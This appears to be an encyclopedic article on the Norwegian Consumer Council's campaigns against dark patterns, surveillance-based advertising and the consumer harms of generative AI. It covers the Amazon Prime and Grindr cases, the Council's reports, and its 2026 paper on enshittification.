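On 29 April 2021 the FTC held an online workshop on dark patterns, and Myrstad joined the panel on how they affect consumers. The other panellists were the law professor Ryan Calo of the University of Washington, the privacy researcher Jennifer King of Stanford and the computer scientist Jonathan Mayer of Princeton. According to the FTC's *Bringing Dark Patterns to Light* (2021), two of the agency's lawyers moderated. The panel covered how dark patterns affect privacy, purchases and choice of content, and what makes them legally deceptive or unfair. A senator and a member of the House of Representatives gave opening remarks at the workshop.

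Thirteen months later, at the CPDP privacy conference in Brussels, Myrstad discussed policy solutions with FTC Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter, the designer Kat Zhou and Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the European Parliament. The panel's questions included how AI would affect dark patterns. The summary in the Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue's *Manipulative Design Practices Online* (2022) describes the GDPR and the FTC's general powers as not fully equipped to deal with manipulative design at scale.

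In 2022 the Council published *Insert Coin*, a report on video game loot boxes, whose contents buyers learn only after paying. That November it published *Enough deception!*, which presented a survey of Norwegian consumers' experiences with deceptive design and their attitudes to it.

### From complaint to settlement

Amazon changed its Prime cancellation process in Europe first. The European Commission and national authorities opened talks with the company in 2021, after the complaint from BEUC, the Council and TACD. Amazon began by labelling the cancel button more clearly and shortening the text, according to the website Deceptive Design. In July 2022 it agreed to let customers in the EU and the European Economic Area cancel in two clicks. Like Tinder, Amazon made these changes without a court ruling on whether it had broken the law.

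American customers waited longer for an easier way to cancel. The FTC opened an investigation in March 2021, and in September 2022 its staff published a report based on the workshop, which listed obstacles to cancellation among the main types of dark pattern. The agency sued Amazon in June 2023, alleging that the company had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and had knowingly made it hard to leave. Amazon's internal name for the cancellation process was "Iliad", after Homer's epic poem. The FTC said that cancelling on a computer involved four pages, six clicks and fifteen options, and that Amazon had simplified the process only in April 2023, under pressure from the agency. *Getting Trapped in Amazon's "Iliad Flow"* (2023) later used the complaint documents to map how dark patterns work together over a whole user journey. Most earlier studies had looked at static images or isolated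 types of dark pattern.

Amazon settled for $2.5 billion in September 2025, a few days into the trial, without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement consisted of a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in customer refunds, though the Norwegian Consumer Council (2025) announced it as a "record fine" following its own report. Myrstad called the outcome "clear evidence that strong transatlantic cooperation works".

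The Council can reasonably claim some of the credit. Its report gave American groups a documented case, their letters reached the FTC two months before the investigation began, and the agency then invited Myrstad to its workshop. But the FTC was already interested in dark patterns. It had recently brought a case against the children's learning service ABCmouse, which its workshop agenda cites as an example of enforcement against them. *Taking Action on Dark Patterns* (Hendrix and Sinders, 2021) also notes a statement on the subject by Commissioner Rohit Chopra in September 2020. The Council was not the first to criticise Prime either. Britain's Advertising Standards Authority had ruled in 2019 that one of Amazon's pages could lead people to sign up unintentionally, according to MyJoyOnline.

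The lawsuit went well beyond the Norwegian report. The Council had photographed the screens that customers saw, whereas the FTC could demand internal documents and use them to argue that Amazon knew what it was doing. Half of the case concerned enrolment without consent, which the Council had not investigated. In a ruling shortly before the trial that also concerned enrolment, the judge found that Amazon had broken the law by taking customers' billing details before disclosing the terms of Prime. The report probably helped to start the American case, but the FTC built the case itself. The Council's influence is clearer in Europe, where the authorities took up its complaint directly.

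### Whether new rules are needed

Critics of regulation argue that "dark pattern" is too vague a term to write into law, since all design steers people and the line between persuasion and manipulation is hard to draw. The Center for Growth and Opportunity, an American research centre, argued in its *“Bringing Dark Patterns to Light” FTC Workshop Public Comment* that most dark patterns are modern versions of practices that laws against deception, fraud and unfairness already cover, and that the remaining few are unlikely to do much harm. It also saw little research on whether the harm is widespread.

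One answer to the vagueness is to define dark patterns by their effects, so that regulators don't have to prove what a designer intended. The FTC took this approach in its workshop, which covered interfaces that impair people's choices "intentionally or unintentionally". At the workshop, the law professor Lior Strahilevitz presented experimental evidence of harm from a study in which he and Jamie Luguri tried to sell people identity theft protection they did not need. Mild dark patterns more than doubled the share who accepted, and aggressive ones almost quadrupled it.

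The Amazon case partly supports both sides. The FTC won its settlement under existing laws that do not mention dark patterns, as the critics would have predicted, but the case took more than four years and involved only one company. In July 2025, a federal appeals court struck down, on procedural grounds, a general FTC rule on easy cancellation that would have spared the agency from arguing each case from first principles.

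After the settlement, Myrstad called for new FTC regulations and for similar rules in the Digital Fairness Act, a planned EU law on online consumer protection. The EU's Digital Services Act already forbids online platforms to deceive or manipulate users through design. The ban excludes practices that the directive on unfair commercial practices or the GDPR already covers, as well as online traders that are not platforms. The Commission held a public consultation on the Digital Fairness Act in 2025 and scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states will then have to agree on a text before the act becomes law.

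## Surveillance-based advertising and the call for a ban, 2020 to 2026

After its work on consent screens, the Council investigated where personal data goes once an app has collected it. Much of it goes to companies that sell surveillance-based advertising, the Council's term for advertising that uses tracking and profiling to target individuals or groups. A car maker has always been able to reach car enthusiasts by buying space in a motoring magazine, but surveillance-based advertising also lets it reach them in unrelated apps, such as a recipe app.

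### How an app's data leads to an advertisement

Developers build apps partly from software development kits (SDKs), which are ready-made code from other companies. Some SDKs process payments or report crashes, and others fetch advertisements. An advertising SDK can send data directly from the phone to an advertising company, so the data may never reach the app developer's servers.

Many apps and websites sell their advertising space through real-time bidding, an automated auction that takes place each time someone is about to see an advertisement:

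1. The user opens a screen with space for an advertisement, and the app sends out a request. It may contain the name of the app, the phone's location, the user's age and gender, and the phone's advertising ID, a number that lets companies recognise the same phone in different apps.
2. An advertising exchange passes these details on to companies that buy space for advertisers.
3. The buyers look up the ID in their own records or those of data brokers. One app may have revealed where the user lives and another that she is pregnant, so a buyer can place her in a group such as "expectant parents".
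4. Buyers whose advertisers want to reach that group bid more for the space.
5. The highest bidder's advertisement appears, milliseconds after the request.

The losing bidders receive the data too. According to the Norwegian Consumer Council's *Time to ban surveillance-based advertising* (2021), a single exchange may send hundreds of billions of bid requests a day to thousands of companies. Google and Facebook share less because they rely more on data from their own services, but they too use that data to build detailed profiles.

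### What ten apps sent

The Council asked Mnemonic, the security company that had tested the children's watches, to examine this traffic directly. *Out of Control* (Claesson and Bjørstad, 2020) records what ten popular Android apps sent to other companies between May and December 2019. The Council chose the apps, several of which dealt with dating, health or religion. The testers installed them on an ordinary phone, then weakened its security to read the encrypted traffic. They logged more than 88,000 requests to 216 domains belonging to at least 135 advertising companies.

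| App | Type | Advertising companies contacted | Parties that got the exact location | Parties that got details such as age or gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect365 | Virtual make-up | 72 | 7 | 0 |
| Grindr | Gay dating | 36 | 11 | 7 |
| My Talking Tom 2 | Children's game | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| OkCupid | Dating | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| Muslim: Qibla Finder | Prayer aid | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Tinder | Dating | 7 | 2 | 3 |
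| MyDays | Period tracker | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Clue | Period tracker | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Happn | Dating | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Wave Keyboard | Keyboard themes | 4 | 0 | 0 |

An app with a zero in the table could still be harmful. MyDays sent one company a list of every app on the phone, which can reveal a good deal about the owner. Qibla Finder sent the user's IP address to an advertising company, and anyone who knows which app the data came from can guess the user's religion. OkCupid passed on users' answers to personal questions. Perfect365 at first kept sending the phone's location in the background even after the testers tried to force the app to stop, but a version from September 2019 no longer did.

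These numbers are minimums because the testers could not decode everything they recorded. They also could not see what the recipients did with the data. The ten apps were hand-picked, so the results are weak evidence of how common each practice was, but the testers expected other users of the same apps in Europe to get similar results.

Grindr's traffic shows that users had little control over who received their data. The app sent MoPub, an advertising company that Twitter then owned, the phone's exact position, its advertising ID and the user's age and gender. MoPub then instructed the phone to request an advertisement from another company, AppNexus, and to include the app's name, the advertising ID and the IP address. The phone did so seconds later. Because MoPub chose the recipients as it went along, new ones appeared when Mnemonic repeated the test, and no privacy policy could have given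 users a reliable list in advance.

Another company, OpenX, received keywords including "Gay" and "Bi-curious" as part of the bidding. The marketing company Braze received the type of relationship the user was looking for. The gender Grindr sent did not change when the testers changed it in the profile, so it may have been unreliable. In 2018 the research institute SINTEF had found Grindr sharing users' HIV status with two other companies, but Mnemonic saw no traffic to either.

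Mnemonic credits Myrstad and two colleagues with starting and coordinating the project. *Out of control*, the 186-page main report, set the test results in the context of the wider advertising industry. Wolfie Christl of the research institute Cracked Labs and Zach Edwards, then at the consultancy Victory Medium, wrote it with colleagues.

### The Grindr case

The Council published the report on 14 January 2020 and complained to Datatilsynet the same day about Grindr and five companies that had received its users' data: MoPub, AppNexus, OpenX, AdColony and Smaato. The Austrian privacy group noyb, founded by Max Schrems, helped write the complaints. More than 20 organisations in Europe and elsewhere urged their own authorities to investigate the industry. "The situation is completely out of control," Myrstad said in the Council's *New study* (2020).

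A year later Datatilsynet said it intended to fine Grindr about €10 million. In December 2021 it set the fine at 65 million kroner (roughly €6.5 million), its highest until then. The case covered data that Grindr had shared between 20 July 2018 and 7 April 2020, when the app changed how it asked for consent, according to a timeline by the trade publication PPC Land.

Grindr replied that the findings concerned consent policies from years before. It also accused Datatilsynet of relying on "flawed findings" and "untested legal perspectives", NDTV reported. Its newer policies did not answer the charge, since the fine covered only the period before the change. The argument about untested law was stronger, because the case depended on what counts as valid consent to advertising and whether merely using an app can reveal someone's sexual orientation, two questions that Norwegian courts had hardly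 considered under the GDPR.

Datatilsynet found that Grindr had sent sensitive data to advertising partners without users' consent, according to NDTV. Mnemonic had already pointed out that using Grindr is enough to suggest a person's sexual orientation. According to the law firm CMS, the GDPR places such information in a special category that companies may not use without a specific exemption, and Grindr had no valid one.

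The Privacy Appeals Board upheld the fine in September 2023, and the Norwegian Consumer Council welcomed the decision as a complete success for its complaint in *€ 5,8 million fine for Grindr* (2023). The Oslo District Court also upheld the fine on 1 July 2024, as did the Borgarting Court of Appeal on 21 October 2025. The appeal court called Grindr's assurance that it did not sell personal information for advertising clearly misleading, according to the Council's *Grindr loses appeal* (2025). Myrstad hoped the ruling would end the matter. Grindr did not appeal further, CMS reports, so the case ended without reaching the Supreme Court.

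The Council had won at every stage, but its complaint about 21 months of data sharing took nearly six years to settle. The complaint about AppNexus took even longer. On 2 October 2026 Datatilsynet fined Xandr, as the company was now called, 92 million kroner (about €8.5 million) for its handling of Grindr users' data. Writing for the Council, Kaldestad (2026) explained in *Microsoft company fined 8,5 million euros following complaint* that Xandr had by then become a Microsoft subsidiary. The European Data Protection Board's *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000 for unlawful processing* (2026) lists the GDPR's article on special categories of data among the legal grounds. In Mnemonic's test, AppNexus had received the app's name, the advertising ID and the IP address, but no location, age or gender. This suggests that an app's name can be enough to make a whole transfer sensitive.

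Rijo (2026) reported in *Xandr deleted Grindr records mid-probe, Norway's NOK 92m decision shows* that Xandr had deleted records about Grindr during the investigation. Rijo also noted that Datatilsynet based the upper limit for the fine on Xandr's own turnover, which gave a maximum of €20 million. Microsoft's turnover would have allowed a far higher fine. Chen (2026) reported in *Norway fined a Microsoft subsidiary $9.6 million* that the fine was a new Norwegian record and that Xandr had three weeks to appeal.

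A law firm also sued Grindr in Britain in 2024, on behalf of 12,000 users, over the sharing of their HIV status and other sensitive details with advertising companies. In September 2026 Grindr agreed to pay the users £26 million, or about £2,170 each if they share it equally, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Grindr inngår gigantforlik etter hiv-søksmål* (2026). The Norwegian fines, by contrast, go to the state.

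### The case for a ban

By June 2021 the Council had concluded that complaints against individual companies could not solve the problem. In *Time to ban surveillance-based advertising* it asked for a general ban that would also cover advertising that uses only a platform's own data. It compared the proposal to the bans on asbestos and ozone-depleting CFCs, which had pushed industry towards safer alternatives.

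Some of the harms it described fall on individuals. A company can show people diet products when it knows they feel insecure, or show gambling advertisements to addicts. Advertisers can hide job advertisements from women or advertisements for flats from ethnic minorities, and the people they exclude have no way of knowing. An algorithm can do the same without anyone intending it, for example by treating visits to a mosque as a sign of religion. Stored profiles can also leak. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK used data from ordinary apps to follow the movements of military personnel.

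Surveillance-based advertising also harms businesses and society. Automated systems place advertisements on sites the advertiser has never heard of, which helps finance disinformation. Fraudsters use bots to generate fake views that advertisers pay for. The companies that collect data across the most services gain an advantage over publishers and smaller rivals.

The Council argued that consent could not remedy these harms. Nobody can make an informed choice about thousands of unknown recipients, and trying would take hundreds of hours a year of reading legal documents. Dark patterns push people towards accepting, and refusing may mean giving up a service they need. Even a perfectly informed choice would protect only the person who made it. An advertiser can ask a platform to find people who resemble its existing customers, and so reach people with a certain illness without holding any health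 data about them. One user's refusal also does not stop money from flowing to disinformation.

One weakness in the Council's argument is its account of how well profiling works. The Council warned that profiling can manipulate people on an unprecedented scale, but also said that its sellers exaggerate its effects and that many profiles are wrong. It replied that a wrong profile can still exclude someone from a job advertisement. This is a good answer for discrimination but less convincing for manipulation, which requires the profile to be at least partly right.

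The Council's main alternative was contextual advertising, which matches the advertisement to the page. An airline might advertise flights to England next to an article about English football, for example. Contextual advertisements are easier to check because every reader of the page can see the same one. Another option was for consumers to state their interests, for instance in their browser.

### The survey and the joint letter

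The Council published a survey with the report. In June 2021, YouGov interviewed 1,006 adults online from a panel of about 109,000 Norwegians and weighted the answers by age, gender and region.

| Question | Positive | Neither | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies collecting personal information about you online | 11% | 20% | 67% |
| Receiving advertisements based on personal information about you | 20% | 26% | 52% |

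In the Norwegian Consumer Council's *Consumer attitudes to surveillance-based advertising* (2021), 62% of respondents said they often felt they had no choice but to share information about themselves. Asked which facts advertisers should be able to use, from a list that included age, income and search history, 45% chose none. A quarter found tailored advertisements useful, rising to 35% among people under 30.

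The Council summarised the second row of the table by saying that only one in five found such advertisements acceptable. This slightly overstates the finding, since people with no strong feelings may also accept them. The survey also did not ask whether people would rather pay for services or see more advertisements, the trade-off the industry says they face. But it does show that few Norwegians actively welcomed tracking. "Most of us do not want to be spied on online," Myrstad said in the Norwegian Consumer Council's *International coalition calls for action against surveillance-based advertising* (2021).

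The Council sent the report to policymakers with a letter from 55 organisations and more than 20 experts. Besides consumer and privacy groups, the signatories included the Norwegian Cancer Society and UNICEF Norway. They asked the EU to consider a ban as part of the Digital Services Act, which it was then negotiating. They asked the US only for a federal privacy law, which it still lacked. Fourteen companies later called for a ban as well, according to the Norwegian Consumer Council's *Ban surveillance-based advertising*.

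TACD took up the same question in an online discussion between Alexandra Geese, a German member of the European Parliament, and Lori Trahan, a member of the US House of Representatives. Myrstad moderated. Geese's *Invitation on transatlantic dialogue* listed two questions for discussion: whether a ban was the right way to protect consumers from manipulation and discrimination, and what else would be needed to repair the advertising system.

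### Whether advertising pays without tracking

Opponents of a ban argue that it would hurt small businesses and publishers of free content. A workshop that makes saddles cannot afford to advertise to everyone to reach a few riders, whereas a large company with a famous brand can. Profiling lets the workshop pay to reach only likely buyers. Publishers can also charge more for ad space when advertisers know who will see it, and if that income fell, they might have to charge readers or produce less.

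In 2025 the Norwegian advertisers' association warned against rules that would apply only in Norway. The authorities could enforce a national ban immediately against Norwegian newspapers, but would find it difficult to enforce against platforms based elsewhere in Europe.

The Council's best examples of publishers doing well without surveillance-based advertising were the Dutch public broadcaster NPO and the *New York Times*. NPO's advertising revenue rose by up to 79% after it switched to contextual advertising, and the *Times*'s revenue kept growing after it stopped targeting European readers with surveillance-based ads. Both publishers are large and well known, and the NPO figure comes from Brave, a company whose browser blocks trackers. The Council admitted that it did not know whether most publishers could do the same.

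Broader studies disagree about how much tracking cookies raise publishers' revenue. Marotta, Abhishek and Acquisti (2019), which the Council cited, found an increase of only about 4%. In an experiment that Google published the same year, disabling some users' tracking cookies cut the 500 largest publishers' revenue from those users by an average of 52%. But Google's experiment probably overstates the effect of a ban, because advertisers could still spend their money on users with cookies, which a ban would prevent.

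Publishers' income also depends on their share of what advertisers spend. The Council cited a 2020 industry study in which only half of advertisers' spending reached publishers. If a publisher that now receives 50 of every 100 kroner could keep, for illustration, 80% by selling contextual space more directly, advertisers could cut their spending to 62.50 kroner before the publisher lost income. Publishers could therefore gain even if untargeted space sold for less.

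The Council's evidence mainly concerned publishers. Its report had no comparable figures for small advertisers such as the saddle maker, so the objection still stands for them.

### Partial limits in the EU, and none yet in Norway

The EU adopted the Digital Services Act in 2022 without a general ban on surveillance-based advertising. The Act prohibits online platforms from showing advertisements based on profiles that use sensitive data, such as religion, health or sexual orientation, even if the user consents. Platforms also may not use profiling to target advertisements at anyone they know "with reasonable certainty" to be a minor. Other profiling remains legal if it complies with the GDPR.

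The Council regarded both limits as too weak and explained why in *Forbrukerrådets høringssvar på utkast til ny lov om digitale tjenester*, its response to the Norwegian government's draft law on digital services. Myrstad and the acting director, Gunstein Instefjord, signed the response in 2025. The Council argued that platforms often do not know who is a child, and that the rule covers only advertisements on their own services. It also argued that sensitive data is hard to separate from other data, because a phone's location can reveal that its owner was in a Catholic church or a gay bar. It therefore repeated its call for a general ban.

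The proposed ban had some political support. In 2022 the Norwegian parliament asked the government to study how far Norway could go in banning surveillance-based advertising on its own, as the majority of a government-appointed privacy commission had recommended. Three years later the Council was still asking for this.

The Council also wanted regulators to be able to go to court when an appeals board overturns their decisions. A company that loses before the Privacy Appeals Board can sue, as Grindr did, but Datatilsynet cannot. The Council argued that this could tilt the case law in companies' favour over time.

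The government's draft would bring the Digital Services Act into Norwegian law, but it could not take effect until the act became part of the European Economic Area agreement, which had still not happened in May 2026. Norwegians therefore lacked even the limited protection that people in the EU already had, and the call for a general ban had not been met.

### Fraudulent advertisements

On 21 May 2026, consumer organisations across Europe complained to the European Commission and national authorities that Meta, TikTok and Google were doing too little about financial fraud on their platforms. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess and reduce such risks. The act was delayed in Norway and did not yet apply there, so the Council could only notify the Norwegian authorities and ask which existing laws they could use. Myrstad signed the letter with the Council's director, Mette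 Fossum.

The organisations had collected nearly 900 cases of probable fraud in 13 countries between December 2025 and March 2026. According to the Norwegian Consumer Council's *Forbrukerorganisasjoner sender inn klager i henhold til DSA*, the platforms' public claims often differed greatly from what users experienced. The cases show that such fraud was easy to find in many countries, but not what share of all advertisements it made up. The Council asked for a thorough investigation, and for fines if the companies continued to break the rules.

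Reuters reported in November 2025 that, according to internal documents, Meta had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. People who clicked on one scam advertisement were likely to see more, because Meta's system treated the click as a sign of interest. Meta called the 10% figure "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the documents gave a selective view of its work against fraud.

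## Generative AI and the decline of digital services, 2023 to 2026

ChatGPT was released to the public in November 2022, and by February 2023 the Norwegian Consumer Council was working on a report about what such systems could do to consumers. The report, *Ghost in the machine* (2023), came out on 20 June. It draws mostly on research, press reports and legal analysis, whereas the Council's campaigns on toys and apps had relied on product tests. Outside contributors included BEUC, Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now, and Marija Slavkovik and Anja Salzmann of the University of Bergen.

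### Ghost in the machine

Generative AI can give wrong answers in convincing language. Meta took down the public demo of Galactica, a model trained on scientific articles, soon after its release because the text it generated contained errors and biases. Chatbots that write in the first person, use emojis and seem to have feelings can manipulate people. Among the harms, the Council also lists discrimination, fraud, security flaws, energy and water use, and the use of cheap labour in poorer countries to moderate content. Companies train their models on people's photos and writing, usually without asking.

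Some of these problems resemble the dark patterns the Council had already studied. A chatbot may give only one answer, while a search engine shows a page of results. If someone asks a shopping assistant for the best coffee machine, it could steer them to the product its owner profits from without showing them the alternatives.

It can also be hard to tell who is responsible for a harm, because one organisation may assemble the training data, another train the basic model, a third adapt it and a fourth build it into a service. The Council wanted clear rules on which of them is liable. Closed models make this harder, because outsiders cannot see how they work unless the owner lets them. Anyone can inspect an open model, but its developer cannot stop others from removing the content filters, so the Council did not regard openness as a complete solution.

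Above all, the Council wanted authorities to apply existing law at once, without waiting for the EU's AI Act, which was still under negotiation. It also asked for:

- a right to deal with a human instead of an AI system where relevant, at no extra cost
- a right to have personal data deleted from models
- independent audits and a public register of basic models
- powers for authorities to recall products or order companies to delete algorithms
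- approval before launch for some uses, such as those that might exploit children
- disclosure of any commercial interests that influence an answer.

The Council and 14 other organisations, including TACD, called on policymakers and regulators to act. Groups from 14 European countries asked their national authorities for urgent investigations, according to BEUC's *Consumer groups call on regulators to investigate generative AI risks* (2023). Myrstad welcomed the AI Act but pointed out that people were already using the technology. "We are in the driver seat if we choose to be," he said in the Norwegian Consumer Council's *New report* (2023).

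### Present harms and catastrophic risk

That spring the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, had published an open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments. Some such calls warned that AI could become powerful enough to threaten humanity's existence. The Council acknowledged that these calls raised real issues of safety and control, but it did not examine artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match human intellectual abilities. It argued that no such systems existed and that whether they ever could was seriously disputed.

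The Norwegian Consumer Council feared that talk of a future "supermind" would distract lawmakers from harms that were already happening, such as discrimination and privacy violations. It even claimed that the argument about existential risk implies that these harms are "inconsequential and marginal". This does not follow, since someone can worry about both. Lawmakers have limited time, so they could be distracted, but the Council mainly cited commentary as evidence and gave no example of a present harm that lawmakers had neglected for this reason.

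Several of the Council's demands, such as independent audits and powers to withdraw a model, could also help against more serious dangers. Its claim that generative models cannot think or reason is less convincing now, given how far their abilities have advanced since 2023.

### Myrstad's case for acting early

Two sets of Myrstad's slides on generative AI include the heading "Technology is not neutral!" He prepared the Norwegian set, *Ghost in the machine* (Myrstad, 2024), for a talk to the standards body Standards Norway, and the English set is in the papers of a Danish parliamentary committee. The Council's report explains that the models have no intentions of their own, but that people make political choices when they select the training data and decide what to use the models for.

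In his slides, Myrstad also warns that power is becoming concentrated, citing the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI. Large technology companies have the computing power to train models and can distribute them to their existing users, as Google did when it added its chatbot to its search engine. Myrstad adds that closed systems make it difficult to hold anyone accountable.

Myrstad concluded from this history that regulation should come earlier. In *Ghost in the machine*, in the Danish papers, he called for learning from "our social media disaster". The Norwegian slides more specifically blame the failure to regulate social media. One objection is that lawmakers who act early know less about how people will use a technology and may regulate the wrong thing. The Council's approach partly addresses this because it starts with general laws on privacy, safety and marketing, and asks for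 new rules that do not depend on a particular technology.

### Training AI on Facebook and Instagram posts

In 2024 Meta told Facebook and Instagram users that it would train AI on their posts and pictures unless they objected. The Council complained to Datatilsynet on 6 June, using a text by noyb, which also complained in other countries. In the Council's *Legal complaint against Metas use of personal content for AI training* (2024), executive director Inger Lise Blyverket called the matter urgent because nobody could remove personal data from a model once training had begun. If so, the right to deletion that the Council had demanded a year earlier would be very hard to put into practice.

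Meta paused the plan that month at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its main privacy regulator in the EU. The company said it was disappointed and called the delay a step back for innovation, according to Inside Telecom's *Meta utsetter omstridt KI-praksis i Europa*. It also said that its approach complied with European law and that it was more open than most competitors.

In April 2025 Meta announced that it would go ahead with its plan. It would use public posts and comments, but not private WhatsApp conversations, according to Fortune's *European users’ public content and conversations will be used by Meta* (2025). Myrstad and Blyverket wrote to the company on 22 May, five days before the planned start. Their letter set out why the plan might be illegal and reserved the right to take action, but did not expressly demand that Meta stop.

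Meta relied on a GDPR rule that lets companies use personal data without consent for a "legitimate interest", provided that they need the data and that people's own rights do not outweigh the interest. The Norwegian Consumer Council (2025) raised several objections:

- Meta had not published a full account of how it weighed its interests against users' rights.
- People who had posted in earlier years could not have expected Meta to use the posts for AI training. The EU's Court of Justice had used similar reasoning against Meta's personalised advertising.
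- Meta had set a deadline for objections, although the GDPR lets people object at any time.
- People without an account could not object, even if they appeared in someone else's photos.
- WhatsApp told users that their exchanges with Meta AI would not train it, but the linked terms said they could.
- The EU's Digital Markets Act, which restricts the largest platforms, requires consent before Meta combines data from Facebook or Instagram with data from another of its services. (The act did not yet apply in Norway.)

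The letter exaggerated the plan by saying Meta would use "any personal data available on users' accounts". Its point about bystanders is stronger, because an opt-out does not help people who cannot use it.

The Irish regulator did not stop Meta from training its AI models. It had identified problems with Meta's first plan, and Meta had since made changes. The regulator then asked Meta to report by October on how well the safeguards worked, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta to report to DPC on AI-model training* (2025).

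The day after the Council sent its letter, the Higher Regional Court in Cologne also sided with Meta. It refused an urgent ban requested by the consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia, heise online's *Urgent decision* reports. The judges accepted that Meta could not fully anonymise the data but found that its interest in developing AI outweighed users' privacy. They relied partly on Meta's sworn assurance that details such as home addresses would not enter the training data, according to The Decoder's *Meta can use public Facebook and Instagram data for AI training*.

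The court also found no breach of the Digital Markets Act, but it had no time to consult the European Commission or the EU's Court of Justice. Nobody can appeal the refusal, though a full trial could still end differently, according to Mondaq's *Use of personal data for AI training does not violate DMA*. In March 2026 the Irish regulator decided one of noyb's complaints about the training, and noyb lists that complaint as lost.

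### Biometric identification and smart glasses

Two of the Council's other concerns also centre on bystanders. In 2025 it proposed changes to Norway's planned AI law, above all a ban on remote biometric identification, which means recognising people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. The EU's AI Act restricts police use of live identification in public places but allows exceptions, such as searches for missing people. In July 2026 Myrstad called on the authorities to examine a ban on smart glasses, which can contain a camera and microphone.

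The Council's older method of reading a product's terms does not work in either case, because passers-by have not accepted any terms. Germany's ban on the Cayla doll is a closer precedent because it targeted hidden transmitters, regardless of what the owner had agreed to.

### Why digital services get worse

On 27 February 2026 the Council published a more general explanation of the problems it had been fighting. The main authors of the Norwegian Consumer Council's *Breaking Free* are Ailo Krogh Ravna and Linn Høgåsen. They adopted the word "enshittification" from the writer and activist Cory Doctorow, who coined it for the deliberate worsening of digital services. The process has three stages, which Facebook illustrates:

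1. The company attracts users with a good service that is free or artificially cheap. Facebook offered a useful way to keep in touch with friends and family.
2. Once users find it hard to leave, the company makes the service worse for them and better for business customers. Facebook showed fewer posts from friends and more advertisements and promoted content.
3. Once businesses also depend on the service, the company exploits them too. It can charge them to reach people who already follow their pages, while advertisers get less for their money but stay because their customers are there.

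Users put up with this because they would have to persuade their friends to move as well. Other services keep customers because they have already spent money on equipment. After the Norwegian smart home company Futurehome went bankrupt, its new owners began charging about 1,200 kroner a year for functions that had been free. Customers who refused to pay lost important features of equipment they had installed.

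The best evidence that a dominant company can lower its quality without being punished comes from court documents showing that Google studied the question in 2020 and found it could make its search engine worse without losing much revenue. Most of the other evidence consists of individual examples, which cannot show how much digital services have declined overall. The paper also stretches the term to cover supermarket loyalty schemes and subscriptions for heated car seats, and if every unwelcome charge counts, the theory becomes difficult to disprove.

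In the Norwegian Consumer Council's *Digital products and services are getting worse* (2026), Myrstad said that many small changes may each seem trivial but together ruin a product. He said Meta had no incentive to protect its users, partly because it earned money from fraudulent advertisements.

### Three claims about generative AI

Ravna and Høgåsen first claimed that generative AI makes existing services worse. Companies switch it on by default, make it hard to remove and put it where people will press it by accident. WhatsApp, for example, combined its search function with Meta AI. Accidental use makes demand look higher to investors. Australia's consumer authority sued Microsoft for raising the price of Microsoft 365 subscriptions after adding an AI assistant, allegedly while hiding that customers could avoid the increase.

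Customer service is another example. The payment company Klarna said AI had replaced 700 human agents, but reversed course when quality and customer satisfaction fell. In November 2026, the Council published a report on reaching a human in customer service, a right it had asked for in *Ghost in the machine*.

The second claim was that generative AI fills the internet with poor content. The music service Deezer reported that AI had generated more than 28% of the music uploaded to it, though this figure does not measure how much of that music people listen to. A more serious danger is that AI summaries in search engines take visitors away from the websites that supply the information. Publishers may then close down or put their work behind paywalls, leaving less information available to readers and future search engines.

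Thirdly, they predicted that AI services themselves would get worse. They doubted that providers could make the systems efficient enough to close the gap between what subscribers paid and the far higher cost of offering and maintaining the services. Providers would therefore have to turn to advertising, sponsored answers, paywalls or large price rises, and were otherwise "unlikely to stay afloat".

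### Testing the forecast

The forecast about advertising was already coming true when the Norwegian Consumer Council made it. Snapchat was using conversations with its chatbot to target advertisements, Meta had announced a similar plan, and OpenAI had announced advertising in its consumer services. Sponsored answers would be worse than advertisements shown beside answers, because users might not notice that someone had paid for the advice.

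The financial argument looks less certain. If subscriptions do not cover costs, providers are losing money now, but they will not necessarily have to raise prices or fail soon. Costs could come down, and Google, Microsoft and Meta can pay for AI out of their other businesses. The Norwegian Consumer Council itself described such cross-subsidies as common in the first stage, while a company is still attracting users. The subsidies may only postpone the problem, since the company expects to earn the money back later.

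Competition from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also makes it harder to raise prices. The image generator Stable Diffusion, for example, needs no subscription and runs on a computer with a fairly powerful consumer graphics card, as the Norwegian Consumer Council noted in 2023. A business that runs its own copy can keep using it even if the developer changes its plans. However, most consumers use an app that someone else controls, and the best models may still become more expensive.

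The forecast also omits a step in the Council's own theory. Losing money gives a provider a reason to make its service worse, but customers will put up with this only if they cannot easily leave. People stay on Facebook mainly because their friends use it, whereas a chatbot is just as useful to someone whose friends don't have it. Users may still become locked in when AI is part of their office software or when they grow attached to it, as users of the companion chatbot Replika did. Raising prices only to cover costs is also different from exploiting customers who cannot leave. More advertising and some higher prices therefore seem likely, but the Council did not show that all AI services must decline as Facebook did.

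### Remedies and the letters of February 2026

Ravna and Høgåsen's main remedy was to make it easier to leave a service. Interoperability lets different services work together, as when a Gmail user writes to someone with an Outlook address. Portability lets people take their photos, messages or playlists with them. The Digital Markets Act had already led Meta to start connecting WhatsApp with two other messaging services, and Ravna and Høgåsen wanted similar rules for social media. For chatbots, portability probably matters more than interoperability, since people do not need chatbots to reach their friends.

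The Council also wanted outside developers to be able to offer add-ons, such as a different way to sort a social media feed. Opening a product to outsiders can create security risks, as the Council knew from the doll that any nearby stranger could connect to. Interoperability therefore needs safeguards that let the owner decide who gets access.

Public procurement could create a market for alternatives. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein expected to save €15 million a year on Microsoft licences by switching to open-source software, which required a one-time investment of €9 million. The authors also wanted public funding for open-source projects and closer scrutiny of large companies' acquisitions. They thought authorities should in some cases separate cloud computing from the AI services that depend on it, because Microsoft, Amazon and Google can favour AI companies they have invested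 in.

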